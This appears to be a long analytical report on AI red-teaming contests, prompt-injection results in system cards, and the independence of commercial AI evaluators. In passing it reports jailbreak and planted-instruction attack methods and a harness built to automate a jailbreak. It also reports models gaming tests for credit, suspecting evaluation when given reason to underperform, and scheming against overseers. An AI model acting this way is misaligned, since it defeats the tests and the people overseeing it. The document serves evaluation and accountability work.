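The best-documented examples of the method are Gray Swan's contests. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment*, a paper by researchers at Gray Swan and the UK AI Security Institute, describes one that ran from 8 March to 6 April 2025. The institute, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind sponsored it. Anthropic and Google DeepMind joined after it had begun, and their money helped raise the prize pool to about $170,000, according to Gray Swan's *Google DeepMind and Anthropic Join as Agent Red-Teaming Challenge Sponsors*.

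*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a contest whose organisers used 22 models, some of them not yet public, from eight developers to power agents in 44 simulated jobs. One agent was a medical clerk with access to 100 patients' records, and contestants had to make it reveal another patient's information. Other agents sold medicines or did the shopping. The organisers hid the models' names from contestants and added new targets each week.

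Contestants could attack an agent directly or through planted instructions. An automated judge gave a quick verdict, which contestants could appeal to human experts from the government institutes. Contestants had little reason to appeal when the judge wrongly credited them with a success, so the appeals probably corrected only wrongly rejected attacks. The researchers used a stricter automated judge when they later chose attacks for a permanent benchmark.

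Almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts, more than 62,000 of which produced a violation. Every model broke its rules at least once for every type of forbidden behaviour. Planted instructions succeeded 27.1% of the time, compared with 5.7% for direct attacks. Anthropic's Claude models were the most resistant, but larger or more capable models were not reliably safer. Attacks that had worked on the most resistant models also tended to work on the others.

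These results are good evidence that determined attackers could break all of the leading agents of early 2025, but weaker evidence for an exact ranking. OpenAI's o3 joined late, and the researchers caution that this may have inflated the success rate of attacks against it. The organisers also awarded some prizes for the number of successful attacks, which gave contestants a reason to repeat ones that already worked.

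Published summaries give different totals, partly because some count different things and partly because some describe another contest. In the talk *Current State of AI Agent Security*, Gray Swan researcher Zou (2025) gives approximate figures for the March–April contest: 50 agents, more than 2 million chats and 60,000 violations. The 50 agents seem to be a rounded count of the simulated jobs, since Zou describes each agent as having its own role and policies, whereas the paper's figure of 22 counts models.

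*Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards agency NIST, covers a later contest. Its numbers match those of Dziemian and colleagues, whose contest lasted three weeks, offered $40,000 in prizes and tested only planted instructions. Both contests seem to have taken place in 2025, so they are easy to confuse. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the developer Reflection AI, dates the first contest in the later series to the last quarter of 2025.

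| Source | Contest | Models | Attempts | Successes | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* | March–April 2025 | 22 | About 1.8 million | Over 62,000 | Almost 2,000 |
| Zou | March–April 2025 | "50 agents" | Over 2 million | 60,000 | Not given |
| Dziemian and colleagues | Late 2025 | 13 | 271,588 | 8,648 | 464 |
| CAISI | Late 2025 | 13 | Over 250,000 | At least one per model | Over 400 |

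Dividing 62,000 violations by 1.8 million attempts gives a success rate of 3.4%, or one in 29. Zou puts it at one in 25. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* reports an overall rate of 12.7% because the researchers divided by user sessions, each of which could include several attempts.

In the later contest, the choice of denominator changes the success rate by a factor of four. Contestants could try an attack, look at the agent's response, and submit only the attempts they thought had worked. They succeeded in 3.2% of all attempts but in 12.8% of submissions. Dziemian and colleagues use all attempts as the denominator, but a firm could report the higher rate from the same data by counting only submissions.

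### What one system card reveals

Anthropic's July 2026 *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 includes two kinds of Gray Swan test. The first uses recorded attacks from a later contest in the same series. Gray Swan built this benchmark with Anthropic, other developers and the British and American government institutes. It has 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks, chosen because they worked on many models. An attacker had a 0.2% chance of succeeding against Opus 5 in one attempt and a 2.0% chance within 15 attempts. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the figures were 3.1% and 20.0%.

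The second test uses Shade, Gray Swan's automated attacker, which made 200 attempts at each scenario. The figures below are for models that reasoned before acting and had no extra safeguards.

| Model | Coding: attempts that worked | Coding: scenarios broken | Computer use: attempts that worked | Computer use: scenarios broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.56% | 13 of 40 | 0.54% | 1 of 14 |
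| Claude Opus 4.8 | 7.03% | 23 of 40 | 7.14% | 7 of 14 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 0.45% | 8 of 40 | 0.82% | 4 of 14 |

Anthropic reports the number of attempts, the number of scenarios, the safeguards, and the results counted both ways. Opus 5 is clearly harder to attack than Opus 4.8, since it did much better on the same tests. But "0.56%" and "13 of 40" describe the same test of the same model. By the usual definition of attack success rate after 200 attempts, the coding figure is 32.5%, although Anthropic leads its commentary with 0.56%.

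The two counts also show that attempts are far from independent. If each coding attempt had an independent 0.56% chance of success, Shade should have broken about 27 of the 40 scenarios. In the computer-use test, all of the roughly 15 successes came from one scenario, so Opus 5 has a specific weakness in that scenario that is not visible in the low average.

Small differences between results deserve little weight. In the coding test, Shade broke 8 scenarios against Mythos 5 without Anthropic's safeguards and 11 with them. The safeguards are unlikely to have made the model easier to attack, so the increase is more plausibly random variation.

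Comparisons with other developers' models are less certain. Anthropic tested its own models without extra safeguards but reached its competitors' models through their public services, which may include some. Any such safeguards would have helped the competitors, so they can't explain Opus 5's lead. Anthropic could, however, have gained an advantage by training on earlier attacks. After the late-2025 contest, Gray Swan gave each participating developer the successful attacks on its own models. Nothing public shows whether Anthropic trained on them before this test, and other developers had the same opportunity.

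It is also unclear how well Opus 5 would resist people who attacked it directly. The recorded attacks came from an earlier contest, and Shade's developers trained its coding attacks on older models, so these attacks may miss weaknesses that are new in Opus 5. In the late-2025 contest, none of the attacks that had beaten Alibaba's Qwen3 VL worked on Claude Opus 4.5. Gray Swan chose its benchmark attacks for their success across models, which reduces this problem but does not remove it. Earlier Anthropic cards included results from people attacking the newest model for prize money, but that programme was not ready when Anthropic released Opus 5.

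Anthropic also does not say who chose the Shade scenarios, whether Gray Swan's staff ran any of the tests, or how much it paid Gray Swan. Anthropic says it ran most of the card's evaluations itself, and its wording suggests it ran Shade too. If so, the headline numbers come from Anthropic running Gray Swan's tool, which is a weaker form of outside testing than the mention of Gray Swan implies.

Readers also can't easily follow progress from one system card to the next. Anthropic has stopped reporting the benchmark that grew out of the March–April 2025 contest, because its models had scored at or near the best possible result for several releases. The replacement uses different scenarios and allows fewer attempts, so the 63% for Opus 4.5 within 100 attempts can't be compared directly with the 2.0% for Opus 5 within 15. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, from September, reports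 results similar to or better than those of Opus 5 on every prompt injection test. It also warns that the new model is more likely than earlier ones to follow some malicious instructions.

### OpenAI's advice to its evaluators

Clients can also influence a result by advising evaluators on method. In *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations*, published in May 2026, OpenAI asks evaluators to state whether they are measuring the most a model can do, the strength of its safeguards, or the difference between models, because each purpose needs a different test.

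Much of the advice concerns the harness, the software that gives a model its tools during a test, keeps track of its work and may let it retry after a mistake. GPT-5.5 did better at long hacking tasks on OpenAI's simulated networks when the harness preserved the important details of earlier work, so an evaluator with a simpler harness would have underestimated the model.

A harness can strengthen an attacker as well. Experts at the UK AI Security Institute found one attack pattern that got GPT-5.5 to answer every type of harmful cyber request in their test. They then used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to build a harness that applied the pattern automatically over long tasks. OpenAI supplied the harmful requests, so the developer had some influence over the forbidden behaviours even in a government test.

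A larger effort budget, like a larger k, can raise the score. When the UK institute raised the budget in a hacking test from 10 million to 100 million tokens, performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising at the limit. OpenAI recommends describing such a score as a lower bound on the model's ability. It also suggests reporting the expected cost of each success where evaluators can measure it, since an attack that works once in 100 tries may still be worthwhile if each try is cheap.

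Validity checks establish whether a score measures what it appears to measure. METR first estimated that GPT-5.4 could complete software tasks that take a person about 13 hours. Its reviewers then found that the model had passed some tasks by exploiting flaws in the test, and the estimate fell to about 6 hours when METR stopped counting those passes. A fault can also make a model look safer than it is. In the late-2025 contest, the number of successful attacks on Meta's SecAlign model stopped rising for a while because the service running it had technical problems.

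Some models recognise that they are being tested. Apollo Research gave GPT-5.5 a reason to underperform, because a high score might have led its developers to remove an ability or block its release. The model still answered correctly, but in 52% of those cases its reasoning showed clear signs that it suspected a test. Its good behaviour is therefore weaker evidence of what it would do outside tests.

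There is a good case for OpenAI giving this advice. Its staff know how to get the most out of its models, while an outside team may have only a week to learn. A weak test makes a dangerous model look safe, and most of the guidance pushes evaluators towards stronger tests. The advice is public, so others can criticise it, and the disclosures it recommends would make OpenAI's own system cards easier to check.

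OpenAI is advising the people who judge it, some of whom it pays. An evaluator that hopes for more work may treat a suggestion as an instruction, though no public evidence shows that this has happened. Evaluators who all follow one company's method may also miss the same problems. Some of the advice could favour OpenAI more directly. OpenAI proposes using the open-source version of Codex as a common harness for comparing companies' coding agents, but competitors' models may perform worse in software that OpenAI designed around its own models.

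OpenAI's most sensitive advice is its warning that a test can exaggerate a danger by giving attackers too large a budget. This is true, but someone has to estimate how much a realistic attacker would spend, and the developer benefits from a low estimate. The developer could also dismiss an embarrassing result by saying the test's budget was too large.

OpenAI's advice on drawing out dangerous abilities therefore deserves more trust than its advice on limiting attackers, because stronger tests of ability are more likely to produce findings that delay a release. Evaluators also don't have to depend on the advice. OpenAI asks capability testers to run at least a baseline in Codex, so they can also run a second test in their own harness and publish both scores. Safeguard testers can set the attacker's budget before they see any results and explain how they chose it.

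## What makes an evaluator independent

An evaluator controls its method if it picks its own harness and sets the attacker's budget in advance. The developer may still pay the evaluator, grant it access and decide what it can publish. Developers and evaluators often call such work "independent" without saying which of these ties are absent.

*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) defines evaluators as independent if they can decide how to test, interpret the results and report their findings without undue influence from the developer or whoever supplies the infrastructure. Under this definition, they also need the means to run and repeat their tests and to keep operating over time. Meeting one condition doesn't make up for failing another. For example, an evaluator may be free to publish but rely on computing power that its supplier could withdraw at any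 time.

Adan and colleagues developed this definition to study African research projects and government institutes, so it barely covers shareholders or directors. For commercial evaluators, five kinds of independence need separate tests.

| Independence of | Test |
|---|---|
| Money | What share of the evaluator's revenue comes from this developer, counting everything it sells them? |
| Access | Could the developer stop or weaken the work by withdrawing something? |
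| Method | Who chose the questions, the attacker's budget and the rule for success, and could the evaluator change them midway? |
| Publication | Can the evaluator publish an unfavourable finding without the developer's consent? |
| People or ownership | Does the developer own part of the evaluator, or does anyone who influences the result have shares, a job or a board seat at the developer? |

A developer that hires red-teamers to find flaws before a launch mainly needs them to be skilled and frank. Their independence matters much more once the developer shows the results to customers, regulators or the public as evidence that a model is safe.

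### Applying the five tests

Brundage and colleagues report that in financial auditing, a client typically counts as a threat to the auditor's independence once it supplies 10% or 15% of the firm's annual fees. An evaluation firm that worked only for frontier developers would need at least seven clients paying equal fees to keep each below 15%, and at least 11 to keep each below 10%, but Alice counts only about ten leading developers. A firm with four developers paying equal fees, which is roughly what Irregular's client list suggests, could keep each within 15% only if at least 40% of its revenue came from elsewhere.

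Brundage and colleagues suggest that frontier AI may need a higher threshold for this reason. A higher threshold would make the rule workable, but a firm that gets 30% of its income from one developer would still lose that income if the developer left.

A developer's share of an evaluator's revenue also has to include every service the developer buys. Google, for example, paid Scale AI mainly for training data. If Scale had counted only fees for testing, Google's share might have looked negligible, but a ranking that angered Google could have put 17% of Scale's revenue at risk.

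Very large firms pass the revenue test easily. If Accenture received $1 billion over five years from Anthropic's planned spending on embedded evaluation, the money would be about 0.3% of Accenture's revenue over that period, at roughly $70 billion a year. The Faculty team doing the work could still depend heavily on the contract. The revenue test is therefore more informative if it covers the testing team as well as the whole company.

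METR is financially independent of developers in that it takes no fees from them. It is less independent on access, since a developer that disliked its findings could refuse to let it test the next unreleased model. Free tokens from a developer create a similar dependence. Adan and colleagues consider a charitable grant to be under the evaluator's control, because the provider of the computing power can't take it back, but consider a company's credits to be only partly so.

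Masakhane, an African research community, translated two English tests into six African languages, ran them on models from OpenAI and Anthropic, and published the results independently. But it used free credits from OpenAI, several of its co-authors worked at OpenAI, and either company could have ended its access. Masakhane was therefore independent in its method and publication, but less clearly so in its funding, staffing and access to the models.

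Adan and colleagues studied 12 projects and found that no team that designed an evaluation without controlling its infrastructure achieved more than partial independence. This result partly reflects their scoring rules, which define "partial" as controlling design and publication while depending on infrastructure that someone else can withdraw. So their case descriptions are better evidence than the overall pattern.

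Evaluators that depend less on a developer for access tend to see less of its systems. An evaluator that refused all access a developer could revoke would be unable to examine unreleased models or internal logs, and could test only what is available to the public.

Method is easier to judge because a report can describe it. The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes assessments that confirm a developer's own tests or claims from those that add an independent method. Confirmation can catch errors, but the developer still chooses the questions. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to define their own measures and criteria for success, and to widen the scope if they find something unexpected.

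They also recommend writing down the protocol before testing, so that nobody can choose the criteria to suit the results. The two aims conflict if an evaluator departs from the protocol during testing. Kalkar and colleagues propose a sensible compromise, in which reports separate the results of planned tests from anything the evaluator found by exploring further.

Even a well-designed method can lose its independence if the developer learns the questions. SecureBio, the biosecurity group, keeps some of its test questions entirely private and checks whether models do worse on those than on questions it has shared. It gives developers only summary scores, which makes it hard for them to train a model on particular tasks.

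An evaluator may control how it tests a model but not who sees the results. In early 2025, Scale AI announced that it had become the first independent model evaluator for the US AI Safety Institute, since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Developers could have Scale test their models and then choose whether to share the results with the institute, so they could withhold a bad score however rigorous the testing had been.

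A public register can list jobs, shares and board seats, but social ties are harder to record. Kalkar and colleagues cite research by Bogen, O'Shaughnessy and Gueorguieva, who find that evaluators and developers' staff often share friends, professional networks and ideas about which AI risks matter. An evaluator with no financial link to a developer could therefore overlook the same dangers as the developer's staff. Evaluators can partly address this by hiring from other fields, but no simple test would show whether they had succeeded.

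### What AEF-1 requires

The field's main attempt at a shared standard is AEF-1, *Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*. The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluation organisations, issued the first version in December 2025, with Conrad Stosz of Transluce as lead author. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) lists the forum's founding members as Transluce, METR, RAND, SecureBio, Princeton University's Holistic Agent Leaderboard, the Collective Intelligence Project, Meridian Labs and the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute. It also reports that the European AI Office has endorsed key provisions of AEF-1. The founders do not include Alice, Gray Swan, Irregular, Scale or Haize Labs, so nonprofit and academic groups largely shaped a standard that commercial evaluators may have to meet.

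AEF-1 forbids fees that depend on the result, but it does not require evaluators to work unpaid. SecureBio, which helped write AEF-1, asks some for-profit developers to cover the cost of an assessment, accepts no funding for other assessments, and discloses the arrangement in each public report.

AEF-1 also requires evaluators to disclose possible conflicts of interest, including financial dependence. Kalkar and colleagues explain that anyone who directly owns shares in the developer, or has an immediate family member who does, should take no part in evaluating it, even if they disclose the conflict.

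An independent evaluator decides the scope and methods of its work and how to present the results. Under the standard Adan and colleagues describe, it also needs enough time, enough computing power to explore and repeat tests, and at least the freedom to send the model any question it likes. Access to the model's internal workings is preferable but not required.

SecureBio's account of its own practices shows how an evaluator can apply these rules. It asks for versions of the model with and without safeguards and names the versions it received. If it considers its access inadequate, it says so in its public report. Developers see the report before publication and can identify confidential business information, but they have no authority to remove a result for being unfavourable. When SecureBio withholds something, it says whether the omission materially affects its conclusions. Readers have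 few ways to check this account.

An evaluator that earned 80% of its income from one developer could meet AEF-1's disclosure requirement by saying so. Readers would then know to be cautious, but the evaluator would still have a strong reason to keep its client happy. AEF-1 sets conditions for a particular evaluation, but much of a firm's dependence on a developer comes from wanting future contracts.

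### Safeguards for the whole firm

Brundage and colleagues go further in *Frontier AI Auditing*, which looks ahead to a profession of AI auditors. Stosz contributed to both documents, so they are not fully separate sources. But they address different problems, and most of the extra safeguards in *Frontier AI Auditing* concern the firm and its staff.

Brundage and colleagues agree that pay must not depend on results, but they think this is not enough, because an auditor may still expect a favourable report to bring more work or continued access. They therefore want audit firms not to rely heavily on any one client. They also recommend standard contracts, which would make it harder for a developer to shop around for an evaluator that accepts weaker terms.

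They are more lenient than AEF-1 about shareholdings. They would bar lead auditors from directly owning shares in the company under audit, but let other team members keep theirs if they disclose them. Many experts on frontier models own shares because they used to work for a developer, and they may be unable to sell quickly while the company remains private. Excluding all of them could leave too few people who understand the systems. However, someone with a large personal stake could then carry out important technical work under a lead auditor who has none.

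They also want auditing kept strictly separate from other services, such as consulting. A firm that advises a developer on its safeguards and then audits them is partly judging its own advice. It may also audit leniently to protect a more profitable consulting contract. Kalkar and colleagues go further and argue that evaluators should not sell advice or repairs to any company they evaluate. Two of them work for Humane Intelligence, an evaluation company, so they are proposing rules for their own market.

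Waiting periods address conflicts of interest that arise when people move between evaluators and developers. An evaluator who hopes to join a developer has a reason not to offend it, and a developer's former employee may have to judge old colleagues' work. Brundage and colleagues recommend waiting periods in both directions but don't specify how long they should last. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) gives two examples from US finance. Certain senior bank examiners must wait a year before taking paid work from a bank they examined, and senior audit staff must wait a year before taking a senior financial post at a client.

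*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* also suggests a waiting period before evaluators can join one of the developer's competitors. This would protect the developer's secrets but do little for independence, because evaluators hoping to work for the developer itself could still do so. Contracts need to state which moves they restrict, since a "cooling off" clause could serve either secrecy or independence.

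In a field this small, a full one-year waiting period could exclude too many specialists. Where it would, Brundage and colleagues suggest that recent employees of a developer work as subcontractors on narrow technical questions. They acknowledge that a subcontractor could then do the real work while someone else was lead auditor in name only. Requiring the lead auditor to sign the findings personally, which research has linked to better financial audits, would make that riskier but not impossible.

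METR and Apollo Research have their own conflict-of-interest rules. Four cases since 2024 show that the harder questions for commercial evaluators have come from acquisitions and from people with roles in several organisations.

### When a developer buys its tester

Meta announced on 12 June 2025 that it was investing $14.3 billion in Scale AI and hiring its chief executive, Alexandr Wang (O'Brien, 2025). The investment bought a 49% stake and valued Scale at more than $29 billion. The shares carry no votes, according to Axios' *Meta finalizes $15 billion deal for Scale AI stake* (2025), so Meta did not gain formal control. But Wang remained on Scale's board while leading Meta's work on "superintelligence", and he told Scale employees he would take some of them with him to Meta.

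Within days, other developers were reportedly pulling back too. Fortune (2025) reported that Google, Microsoft and xAI were planning or looking to reduce their work with Scale. OpenAI's case is less clear. Its finance chief had said it would continue working with Scale, but the company then confirmed that it was phasing out the work. According to OpenAI, it had started doing so before the Meta deal, and Scale had supplied only a small fraction of its data (Fortune, 19 June 2025).

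These companies were reacting as buyers of training data. Their main worry was probably secrecy, because a data supplier can infer what a developer plans to train next. Their departure is therefore not evidence that they thought Scale's leaderboards were biased, but it does suggest that developers took a competitor's stake seriously even though it carried no voting rights.

The leaderboards rank Meta's models against those of its rivals, so Scale fails the ownership test whenever it evaluates any of them. It could gain by scoring Meta's models too high or a rival's too low. Scale still does well on the method test, since it writes its own questions. But it keeps most of them private, so outsiders can't check whether they favor one company's models. A body with no financial link to any developer could inspect the private questions without publishing them.

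The deal also shows how the tests can interact, since a firm can become more independent of one developer while its overall position gets worse. Losing Google as a client would make Scale less dependent on Google but could make it more dependent on its remaining clients, including Meta.

In March 2026, OpenAI announced that it would buy Promptfoo, which makes software for attacking AI applications to find their weaknesses. OpenAI planned to build the technology into Frontier, its platform for companies that run AI agents, and said it would continue to develop Promptfoo's free, open-source version. Promptfoo fails the ownership test for OpenAI's models. Tests that OpenAI runs with the software are internal, even if the same software would have counted as an outside firm's tool a year earlier.

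Open code limits the damage. A bank that uses Promptfoo to compare OpenAI's models with Anthropic's can read the attacks, add its own and publish what it finds. If OpenAI weakened an attack that worked well against its models, outside programmers could notice the change and keep using the earlier version. They would find it harder to notice attacks that OpenAI chose not to add. The owner decides which new attacks its engineers work on, and a tool can become less useful for testing the owner's products because nobody updates that part.

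How much of an evaluator a developer owns is a poor guide to how much outsiders can still verify. OpenAI owns all of Promptfoo, but users can inspect and run the open-source tool themselves. They have to trust Scale about questions they cannot see, even though Meta owns only a non-voting minority of the company.

### People with roles on both sides

Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, co-founded Gray Swan and joined OpenAI's board in August 2024. The following month he became chair of its Safety and Security Committee, which reviews the safety evaluations of major new models and can delay a release. When OpenAI reorganised in October 2025, he kept his seat on the board of the controlling nonprofit and gained the right to observe the for-profit company's board meetings.

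OpenAI is also a Gray Swan client and has sponsored its contests. Kolter therefore helps govern a company that buys from the firm he co-founded. If he has a financial interest in Gray Swan, he benefits when OpenAI hires it. Gray Swan's staff may hesitate to embarrass a company whose safety committee their co-founder leads. The committee may also have to decide how much weight to give Gray Swan's findings.

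Kolter's expertise in attacks against language models is a good reason to have him in the post, since a safety committee without such expertise would struggle to question what the company's staff told it. Both of his roles are public, though outsiders can't easily see how he and OpenAI handle the overlap. OpenAI said in March 2024 that it had strengthened its conflict-of-interest policy, but two months earlier *Wired* had reported that the company would no longer give the public its conflict-of-interest rules on request. It is unclear whether Kolter steps aside when OpenAI chooses evaluators or when his committee discusses Gray Swan's results.

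AEF-1's rule on shareholdings covers evaluators who own part of a developer, but Kolter's known link to OpenAI is a board seat. The broader duty to disclose conflicts would still apply. A clear arrangement would be to keep him out of both decisions and mention the connection wherever an OpenAI system card cites Gray Swan.

Gray Swan's public results show no obvious favouritism, since Anthropic's models have tended to do better than OpenAI's. This is only weak reassurance, because much of Gray Swan's work for developers is confidential.

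In July 2024, soon after the firm Gray Swan launched publicly, the technology publication *Pirate Wires* alleged that Dan Hendrycks had a conflict of interest. He directs the Center for AI Safety, whose lobbying arm co-sponsored SB 1047, a California bill to regulate the most expensive AI models. He also owned shares in Gray Swan. The bill would have created demand for outside safety checks, and critics argued that Gray Swan could profit from supplying them.

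Hendrycks answered that he did his work in the public interest. He announced that he would give up his shares in Gray Swan and continue to advise the company without pay. He also challenged the venture capitalists opposing the bill to show that their own motives were pure. The version the legislature passed would have required developers of the largest models to hire a third-party auditor every year, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September.

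This criticism had some merit whether or not Gray Swan had softened or exaggerated a test. It concerned an interest in the law itself, which the five tests of independence do not cover because they examine an evaluator's ties to a developer. Every evaluator stands to gain from a law that requires evaluation, including nonprofits that might attract more grants. Their support for such laws may be sincere, but lawmakers should also hear from people who would gain nothing from them.

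Giving up the shares was a substantial response because it removed Hendrycks's direct financial interest, but he kept the advisory role. He has also advised xAI and, since November 2024, Scale AI, each for a symbolic salary of one dollar. Humanity's Last Exam, his centre's joint project with Scale, ranks xAI's models among others. Hendrycks easily passes a test of independence based on income, but one based on relationships would still require him to disclose these roles and stay out of decisions about how the exam treats xAI.

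### Selling the test and the defence

Several commercial evaluators, including Gray Swan, Alice and Irregular, also sell defences against the weaknesses they find. These firms have an interest in finding problems that their own products or services fix.

A firm that sells both evaluations and a filter can make its filter look better without falsifying any results. Suppose that 100 kinds of attack work against a chatbot and that the firm's filter blocks 60 of them. If the firm tests only those 60, the attack success rate falls from 100% to zero once the customer installs the filter. If it tests all 100, the rate falls only to 40%. Both results are accurate, but a customer who saw only the first would buy the filter and believe the problem was solved. The firm could also rate the 60 attacks as severe and the other 40 as minor.

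The firms can reasonably reply that someone who knows how attackers work can build a better defence, and that a firm that sees new attacks every week can update its filter sooner than one that reads about them later. The Arena attacks that help to train Cygnal, Gray Swan's filter, would be difficult to replace with made-up examples. Customers also usually want a remedy, so a report that listed 60 weaknesses and offered no help fixing them would be more independent but less useful to a company with a product to launch.

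Customers can check some of the findings. Gray Swan promises transcripts that customers can reproduce, which would make it easy to expose an attack that never worked. A firm is more likely to exaggerate in judgements that customers can't check against a transcript, such as which attacks to include, how serious they are and how many tries a real attacker would make.

The usual worry about paid testing is that an evaluator will soften its findings to win another contract from the developer. One that wants to sell a filter may instead overstate them. There is little reason to expect these biases to cancel out. The same firm might understate problems in a confidential report to a developer and exaggerate them in a public report aimed at banks. The incentive can also change after a sale. The firm gains by showing that a customer's chatbot is vulnerable until the customer buys the filter, and then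 gains by showing that the chatbot is safe, because further successful attacks would reflect badly on the filter.

The ban that Kalkar and colleagues propose would stop a firm from selling a test and a repair to the same company, but it would not remove the incentive altogether. Gray Swan could comply by testing Anthropic's models for Anthropic and selling Cygnal only to businesses that use those models. Cygnal would still be worth more to those businesses if they thought the models' built-in safeguards were weak.

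A strict ban also makes more sense for a formal audit that investors or regulators will rely on than for private red-teaming, where the client mainly wants to find and fix flaws. In private red-teaming, a ban would separate the people who understand a weakness from the people trying to repair it. A narrower rule would let the original firm propose and even supply the fix, but another firm would do the final retest, using attacks the original firm had not seen. The customer would still benefit from the original firm's knowledge, and that firm would no longer be assessing its own fix. Frontier developers may find this difficult in specialised areas such as cyber testing, where few other firms could do the retest.

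## Who decides which findings are published

The public learns from a second firm's retest only if someone publishes the result. When the model is unreleased, the decision to publish is mostly the developer's.

### OpenAI's contract terms

The most detailed public evidence is an appendix to OpenAI's November 2025 statement on external testing, which reproduces excerpts from its agreements with outside testers. OpenAI calls the excerpts illustrative, so a given evaluator may have signed different terms. The excerpts seem to come from at least two kinds of agreement, since most of them refer to a "Supplier" performing services but the last mentions a "Researcher". OpenAI doesn't say which evaluators signed which kind.

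The publication clause lets a supplier use its work for research, academic publication and teaching, provided the use is non-commercial and doesn't reveal OpenAI's confidential information without its prior written consent. The supplier also needs OpenAI's written approval before each publication. The excerpt sets no deadline for OpenAI's answer, lists no grounds for refusal, and provides no appeal.

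The ban on commercial use affects businesses most and has little effect on university groups. A commercial evaluator that signed the clause would need separate permission to advertise its findings or to build the attacks it discovered into a product for banks.

OpenAI's definition of confidential information includes its finances, customers and technology, as well as "Supplier Work Product", the evaluator's own output. If an evaluator discovers that an unreleased model can plan a serious cyberattack, that discovery is OpenAI's confidential information, even though OpenAI learned of it from the evaluator. The evaluator can report it to OpenAI in full, but can't warn another developer whose model may have the same weakness, or use what it learned for anything except its work for OpenAI.

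Releasing the model lifts only part of this restriction. The publication clause treats results from "non-public models" as confidential, and a model stops being non-public once OpenAI releases it to the general public. But the clause also counts "versions and snapshots" as models. Evaluators often work with early snapshots or versions with fewer safeguards, which OpenAI may never release, so those results could stay confidential for much longer. Written approval is still required whether or not the model is public.

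The terms of the agreement are themselves confidential, so an evaluator can't disclose what OpenAI was entitled to veto, or what it paid, unless OpenAI consents or has already made the information public. Evaluators can presumably discuss the excerpts OpenAI has published, but not the rest of their contracts.

A supplier can still disclose information that has become public through no fault of its own, that it can show it already knew, or that it lawfully received from somebody else. The passage about researchers is less restrictive. It ends most confidentiality after two years, except for trade secrets, although by then a finding would usually describe a model that most people had stopped using. It also lets researchers publish noncommercial work without approval if the results come from a version available to the general public. Researchers can make disclosures that a law or court requires,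 provided they try to limit them and let OpenAI take part in the proceedings.

OpenAI says it reviews evaluators' publications to protect confidential information and check factual accuracy. Both reasons are sensible, because details of an unreleased model have commercial value, a working attack can help criminals, and an outside team with a week of access may misread what it saw. OpenAI also lists reports that evaluators published after its review: METR's and Irregular's on GPT-5, and Apollo Research's on o1. Apollo's findings were unflattering, as it described o1 scheming against its overseers in some tests.

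OpenAI can block publication, but there is no public case of it refusing an evaluator's report. This is only modestly reassuring, because an evaluator whose report OpenAI had refused probably couldn't say so. The clause as printed also doesn't limit refusals to the two reasons OpenAI gives. OpenAI could remove much of the doubt, without revealing any secrets, by publishing a yearly count of the reports it received, approved, asked evaluators to change, and refused.

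### Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta

Less is public about the other large developers' contracts with commercial evaluators, so readers have to infer the terms from what is published.

Anthropic has been fairly open with METR. It gave METR the unredacted version of its report on Claude Opus 4.6's sabotage risk, and METR (2026) published a review that covers both the argument and the redactions. After the security incidents of summer 2026, Anthropic signed a further agreement that lets its employees share confidential information with METR. But METR takes no fee from developers, so we can't tell from either arrangement whether a firm that Anthropic pays could publish a finding that Anthropic disliked.

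Google DeepMind's habit of leaving its testers unnamed goes back at least to 2024. In its technical report for Gemini 1.5 that year, it said the outside groups included civil society and commercial organisations and were compensated, but it didn't name them. Google has since become more forthcoming. When it released Gemini 3 in November 2025, it named the UK AI Security Institute, Apollo Research and two security companies, Vaultis and Dreadnode, though it added "and more". But the habit has not disappeared. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) quotes part of a September 2026 statement by Heather Adkins, a Google vice president, about a test that had gone wrong. In that part, she refers to Irregular only as "our training partner".

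If a developer names its tester, readers can check the tester's expertise, other clients and links to the developer, and can ask whether the tester accepts the developer's summary of its work. An anonymous tester can object to a misleading summary only by revealing that it did the test, which its contract may forbid. A tester may have good reasons to stay anonymous, for example if it is a small biology team that fears attention from people who want dangerous knowledge. In that case the developer could still state what kind of organisation it hired and whether it paid, and give the name to a regulator.

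Meta's terms are the hardest to judge. Meta sponsors Gray Swan's contests and has used Irregular, but this doesn't show what either firm could publish if Meta objected.

### Four ways a finding can go missing

A weakness may be absent from a system card because nobody tested for it, or because the developer fixed it before release, left it out, or reworded it until it no longer sounded like a weakness. Outside readers may be unable to tell which of these happened.

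Nobody can test for everything, so gaps in testing are often innocent. They are harder to excuse when the developer had reason to expect a danger and declined to pay for the test. Outsiders can detect this more easily than the other three, because they can compare a system card with the developer's safety framework, its previous cards and competitors' cards, and look for missing subjects. For example, a card might cover prompt injection in coding but not in email.

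A developer does nothing wrong by fixing a weakness before release, and the released model is safer. But if nobody discloses the fix, outsiders normally can't detect it, and the public loses useful information. Other developers' models may have the same flaw, and a weakness that took three attempts to fix suggests a more fragile model than one fixed in an afternoon. The developer could describe the type of problem and the result of the retest without publishing the attack.

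Leaving out a finding that still applies to the released model is more serious than leaving out one that no longer does. It can still be legitimate, since the details may amount to instructions for an attacker or the test may have been faulty. An omission is easier to defend if the report marks it, as SecureBio does when it states whether withheld material affects its conclusions. Omissions are least defensible when the developer makes them because the result is embarrassing. These are also very hard to detect, because an outsider would need a leak, a separate report from the evaluator, or a list of planned tests published in advance.

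Rewording is the hardest to judge. Suppose an evaluator reports that it got past a filter in 12 of 40 scenarios, and the developer writes in the system card that external testing "identified opportunities to strengthen safeguards". That wording is true but too vague to be of much use. But a developer may also correct a real mistake, or ask an evaluator to withdraw a conclusion that its data don't support. Readers can distinguish these corrections from attempts to obscure a finding only if they can see both versions. METR came close to providing this for its Opus 4.6 review, which it published in two versions with an appendix on the differences.

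### FrontierMath's undisclosed sponsor

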